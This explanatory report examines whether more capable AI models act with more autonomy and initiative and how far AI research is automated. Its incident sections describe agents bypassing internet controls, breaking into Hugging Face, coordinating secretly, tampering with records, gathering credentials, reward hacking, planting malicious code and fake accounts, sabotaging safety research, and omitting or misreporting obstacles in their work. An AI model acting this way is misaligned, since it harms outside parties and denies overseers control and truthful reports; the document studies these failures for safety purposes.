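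OpenAI has published data on its own researchers, which measure how much they use agents more than how closely they supervise them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that they use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, by mid-August the research division's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and a growing number of researchers had four or more sessions open at once. Nobody can follow four agents step by step, so these researchers must be leaving the agents alone some of the time. Because they work for the company that builds the agents, they may trust them more than most customers would.

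### Ability and permission can move apart

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's measurement of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code use, where even the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these numbers measure different things. METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would do in 42 minutes what takes a person three and a half hours. Users also have good reason to keep checking, because a model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. There is probably an overhang, but the comparison doesn't show how large it is.

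In the winter of 2026, ability and permission more clearly moved in opposite directions. METR's highest published reading doubled in February, from about six hours to about twelve, when it added Claude Opus 4.6. Yet from mid-January to mid-February, the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users had doubled, bringing in people with different habits, and because users had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

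The claim that more capable models can act alone for longer is well supported for software tasks with checkable results, but much less certain for work that depends on judgment. There is moderate support for the claim that people let more capable models act alone for longer. Autonomy has grown as models have improved, but it also depends on experience, default settings and the kind of work.

Neither trend is much evidence that models take more initiative. A model that never did anything unasked could still have a 16-hour horizon, and its users could still approve its every action automatically. METR also looks for runs in which an agent passed by exploiting the scoring and corrects the scores, which removes some unwanted behaviour from the results. In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains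 it to do this, so a developer can make a model more capable and also train it to check with people more often.

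## Whether more capable models pursue goals harder or act without being asked

The remaining version of the claim is that more capable models act more on their own initiative. Whether they also become more goal-directed is a separate but related question, because an agent that tries very hard to finish a task may do things its user never wanted.

### How fully models use their abilities

When a model does badly at a task, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by having models stack simulated blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%, so a good estimate took several readings. The method has three steps:

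1. Test each skill by itself. For example, ask the model to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Simulate how well the model would do on a larger task, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, if it did each part as well as in step 1.
3. Give the model the larger task and compare its actual result with the simulated one.

The score for goal-directedness is

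G = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R* is the simulated result with full use of its skills, and R₀ is the result of choosing at random. Suppose random choices give towers 15 cm high on average, the model's measuring skill should give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

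Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on four tasks, with three to five blocks at a time. In the first, models built the tallest two-block tower. In the second, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, they also had to build the two towers, while the program sometimes replaced an action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth was the same as the third, except that models had to measure the blocks first.

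Most models performed below their own abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring its performance up to its full ability.

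Models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable trait of each model. That trait was not simply capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores.

Eight models from before mid-2025 aren't enough to establish a trend, and all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the program's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. Developers may also have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, in which case the models put in less effort partly because they were pursuing a different goal.

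Tests like this one also look only at behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. As systems become more capable, success on tasks therefore becomes weaker evidence of what they are pursuing. The paper examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour, but presents this as only a first step. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes intervening in a system to test whether it stores a goal or only appears to have one.

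### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model were pursuing a wrong goal, its errors should have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance measures how much the behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. A travel assistant that always books the most expensive flight has high bias, while one that books a different wrong flight each time has high variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

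Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

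The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.3 to 0.05 and variance from 0.3 to 0.15, total error falls by two-thirds, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

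In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error), so the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is some evidence against the idea that AI develops coherent goals of its own as it becomes more capable. But nearly all the tests had a known right answer, and they don't think training had rewarded the wrong thing for these tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error will come to dominate, because more capable models get closer to whatever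 training rewarded. The measure also depends on outcomes, so an agent that cheated on every attempt but failed in a different way each time could look incoherent.

### The incidents of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 looks like a case of training that rewarded the wrong thing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

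Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Chan and colleagues report roughly 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their work.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and as they put more effort into reasoning, some tried increasingly risky approaches. Most already had the answer they needed but had wrongly concluded that the scoring software would require more. Some carried on for days without improving their scores.

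OpenAI traces this partly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The earlier models that did not measure a block twice behaved very differently. Goal-directedness has probably risen since then, but the two settings are too different for a proper comparison.

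Some agents called the activity unethical and declined to take part. One stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence, although the agents' final goal was only to pass a test.

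In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in another cybersecurity test. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

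UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. That may explain why Mythos 5 went online, but it does little to justify the fake accounts.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in a search of its own records that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

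Replays of these incidents suggest that the two models overstepped for different reasons. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was not. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

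All these agents showed initiative, but mostly in how they pursued a goal that people had set. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The incidents therefore give more support to LawZero's worry about training that rewards results than to its suggestion that models pick up goals of their own from human writing.

### Older and newer models

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. In one, the only way to finish a cybersecurity task was to go outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In another simulation, a model could not finish its programming tasks without pushing against the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in. The table lists the models roughly from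 older to newer.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The table shows no steady relationship between capability and initiative. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 did, so on that test the newest models are an improvement on Mythos 5 but not clearly on the models before it. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order of the models, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor that runs the simulations.

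Anthropic also restarted the real incidents just before a harmful step and let different models choose what to do next. In the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. But in an incident involving an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay covers a single turn after a long series of actions, usually taken by another model, so the replays are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had started the task itself.

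Other comparisons are also mixed. UK AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such omissions make it harder for a user to notice that an agent has departed from the plan, although they aren't a form of initiative.

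### Training, test awareness and access

Newer models differ from older ones in both training and capability, so comparing generations can't separate the effects of the two. An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to separating them. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, ever did. Anthropic had made the necessary exploits simple on purpose, so the models differed mainly in willingness rather than skill.

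Changes within a training run also suggest that capability is not the deciding factor. Cheating became more common during the OpenAI run. At Anthropic, biased reasoning (explaining away evidence or rules that stand in the way of a task) fell during reinforcement learning. Opus 5's average score for it in simulated tests dropped from about 4.4 early in that training to 1.7 late in it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Both runs presumably made the models more capable, yet these related kinds of misbehaviour moved in opposite directions. Developers can influence biased reasoning but do not fully understand it, since Anthropic could not find a single cause for the unusually severe biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

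Test awareness could distort the comparisons in either direction. A model that notices it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might attack because it believes its victims are simulated. In every run of Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity task where a model took a severely harmful action, it correctly believed that some part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to take severely harmful actions when they did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they noticed the test.

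A model's stated belief that it is being tested shouldn't fully excuse harmful behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that readily concludes that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not its stated belief is sincere.

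More capable models are also given more access and harder tasks. The July incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with safeguards reduced or switched off, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Developers have little reason to give such tests to models that have no chance of passing. Conditions in ordinary use are different. OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and surrounding program of its public ChatGPT product could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

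Capability also affects how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose a model tries to break into an outside system in 10% of runs, and better skills raise its success rate from 1% to 50%. Successful break-ins become 50 times as common, even though the model is no more willing to attempt them. A rise in serious incidents would therefore be weak evidence that models were taking more initiative.

So far, the evidence suggests that initiative depends more on training and the situation than on capability. Greater capability mainly increases the harm a model can do when it oversteps. Capability and initiative may still be indirectly linked, because a developer who rewards a model for finishing very hard tasks also rewards persistence, and persistence can turn into cheating when the task is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking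 for clarification or stopping safely.

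## Which parts of AI research AI systems now do

The third link between capability and superintelligence is automated research, and AI has taken over some parts of research much more than others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies and groups them into six stages:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
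2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware.
5. Analyse the results.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

Epoch also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews all of it. At level 4, AI does most of the task when given a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are subjective, but the scale is useful because a phrase like "AI does the coding" could mean anything from 2 to 5.

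AI does most in the middle stages and least in the first one, so it is easiest to start with code.

### Writing code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure excludes most quick scripts and experiments because they aren't merged. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically, not written by people.

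The share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of research, partly because people ask for more code when AI makes it easy to produce. Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines a day with or without AI, and AI adds 400 lines for charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have made. AI now writes 80% of the code but has taken over none of the researcher's work. For this reason, the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

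Anthropic's figures are consistent with this effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. People probably write much less than that by hand, because the other 20% includes more than handwritten code, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months. But the 80% figure isn't enough to show whether the effect occurred, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

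The other reason is that writing code is only one stage of research. Somebody also has to decide what the code should test and whether to trust the results, and a one-line change to a training method can matter more than ten thousand lines of tooling.

The quality of the code is also in dispute. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But in a METR study of real software projects, published in March 2026, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat code as finished just because it passes tests.

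AI systems do best when the aim is to improve a number that a program can measure. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up 52-fold, but the comparison with people is fair because they worked on the same task.

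Better models also help people more on this kind of task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight.

### Making data and training environments

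Reinforcement learning needs environments, each consisting of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. Making them by hand is slow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have created alone. AI companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that people once had to do.

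Some systems also set their own problems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods. In one, Absolute Zero, a model invents reasoning tasks and checks its answers by running code. In another, R-Zero, developers alternate between training a model that sets challenges and training one that solves them.

The number of environments is a poor measure of their quality. If the scoring has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it during training, as OpenAI's agents had done before they broke into Hugging Face. Someone who generates a thousand environments can't examine each one closely, so another model will probably do much of the checking. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can steer improvement in the wrong direction.

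### Running experiments and fixing what breaks

OpenAI used Epoch's stages to classify the text that its researchers' agents produced between January and August 2026. The amount of text grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have grown notably since then. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

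In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

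Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures differ on how typical this is. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. This suggests more human involvement at OpenAI, but the two companies define and sort tasks differently, so the figures don't show that Claude needs less help than OpenAI's agents.

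Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An agent looking for one bad setting that causes crashes can at least tell when it has found it, because the crashes stop. It gets no such signal when a training run finishes normally but produces a slightly worse model than it should.

### Designing experiments

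In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude-powered agents designed all the experiments in a research project. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If a strong model learns from a weak model's partly wrong answers, it may copy the mistakes or it may do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

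share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with one another.

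The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. The result is still impressive, because a company can buy more agent-hours much more easily than it can hire researchers. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. The agents may have found methods that suited the test setting better than the underlying problem.

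Other tests also cover several stages at once. A paper in *Nature* in March 2026 describes an automated pipeline, often called the AI Scientist, that generates ideas for studies, carries out the experiments and writes up the results. One of its papers got through peer review, though only for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops generally have lower standards than the conferences themselves. Chan and colleagues call the pipeline an early proof of concept. They also cite PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can automate post-training (the training that follows pretraining), as part of their evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

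### Judging results

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026 its staff gave six models 11 tasks and marked the output against the standard they expect of an employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

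That doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The models did best at clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse at tasks that needed judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

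Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an automated researcher because it has to judge which results to build on.

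Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are an imperfect guide to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies may also get better results by dividing up the work to suit the models. But a misread pilot experiment would be just as damaging at a company that trains models, and probably more expensive. The models are also improving at some of this work. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

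### Choosing what to try

High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026. This is only weak evidence about how well the agents can plan, since a plan takes far less text than a program. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic has tested how well models make a smaller kind of choice, what to do next within a project. In real sessions between researchers and Claude, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview,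 in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic already knew that the person could have done better at these moments. On a second set of 127 moments, when the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and that every research decision resembles one set or the other. Mythos Preview would then beat the researchers more than half the time only if they could have done better in over two-thirds of their decisions. The test is good evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next move, but not that they choose better than Anthropic's researchers overall.

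Models can also help researchers choose between ideas before testing them. Chan and colleagues say that in some situations AI systems predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do. Even a modest advantage would be valuable when each test takes a lot of computing power. But ranking proposed ideas is easier than thinking of a good one.

### How much supervision remains

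Anthropic has also published a figure for its research and development as a whole. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Completing work with only high-level supervision is close to level 4 on Epoch's scale.

This is a much better measure than a share of code, but it still depends on what counts as work. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so counting it as four years of automated labour would exaggerate how much human work AI had replaced. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog raised the same objection to any "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes what work a company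 does.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

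Neither company has a good public test of whether AI could do a researcher's whole job. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

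### What researchers expect

Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from companies and universities similar questions in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described roughly the same progression, in which AI would first speed up researchers' work, then handle parts of projects while people kept overall direction, and eventually run complete research cycles. A year later, the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI seem to match the second stage.

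Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, one of whom thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. Company researchers know more about the best systems, but they also have a stake in them. The sample was small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations.

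Some people are still sceptical. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks the big AI companies are jumping on a "hype train". By contrast, Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Much of the disagreement is about research taste, a researcher's judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If taste limits progress, automating everything else may not achieve much. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. It also suggests that models may acquire taste, as they acquired the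 ability to explain jokes, which they once lacked.

The second part of this reply has some support, since models are getting better at choosing the next step. The first part seems to overlook that fixing what breaks also takes judgment, such as noticing that a text limit caused the missing answers. The results for larger choices are poor so far. Epoch's models reused old ideas, and models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

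Participants at the 2025 workshop had trouble settling the question because each side could explain the other's evidence. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which some people saw as a sign of limited intelligence and others blamed on software tools that developers would soon fix. Similarly, a growing list of automated tasks might mean that the rest will follow, or only that AI companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. A possibility between these two is that research speeds up but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

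Toner and colleagues roughly rank the abilities, from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Direct evidence that AI can do that work may therefore arrive only shortly before full automation, and they suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

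## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

A company can automate much of its research and still improve its models no faster than before. Staff may overestimate how much time AI saves them, or use the saved time on things that matter little. If progress does speed up, the reason may be that the company bought more chips. Testing whether automated research speeds up progress therefore requires measuring both how much research is automated and how fast the models improve, then finding out what caused any change in speed.

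### People's estimates of their own speed-up

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is only of historical interest. The programmers' mistake still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

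METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them would underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once.

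Surveys avoid these problems but bring back the original one. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if AI mostly speeds up less valuable tasks. Respondents also estimated that the value of their work was 1.3 times as high because of AI in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the comparison is a reason to suspect that the other survey answers are too high as well.

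Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have risen quickly. In late 2025, the company's heaviest users of AI reported a median twofold gain. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread whose author suspected this figure was inflated. A later figure, for Claude Mythos, was fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wrote that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the average at about twelvefold.

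The amount of code is a more objective measure than a poll, but it still has to be converted into an estimate of research output. Thomas Kwa of METR tried this with the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). In one common economic model, research output is proportional to code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research if coding used to be half the work, and twice as much if it was a third.

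Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Readers of Kwa's note suggested one way its argument could be wrong. When code becomes easier to produce, a company could test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before, so most of the additional code would go into ideas that don't work.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

An accurate measure of how much AI speeds up researchers would still not measure how much it speeds up AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, roughly explains how the two are related in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on the compute used for training and on how efficiently software turns that compute into capability. These two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. If each supplies half of the growth and AI speeds up only software, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall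 progress to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software supplies two-thirds of the growth, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers' work is in turn only one input to software progress, because they need research compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × research compute).

With the same research compute, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much progress has sped up and how much of that speed-up AI caused, Cotra estimates that doubling progress initially requires research labour to speed up four to nine times. After some months, the required speed-up is about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up means researchers do everything ten times faster, as if ten days passed inside the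 company for every day outside.

The same formula can also estimate how much researchers' self-reported gains speed up AI progress. If AI tripled researchers' speed, software progress would be √3, or about 1.7, times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. These numbers are rough, because the equal weighting is a convenient assumption and AI could also help by designing experiments that need less compute. But a large speed-up for individual researchers will generally lead to a much smaller speed-up in progress on the company's models.

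### METR's assessment of Anthropic

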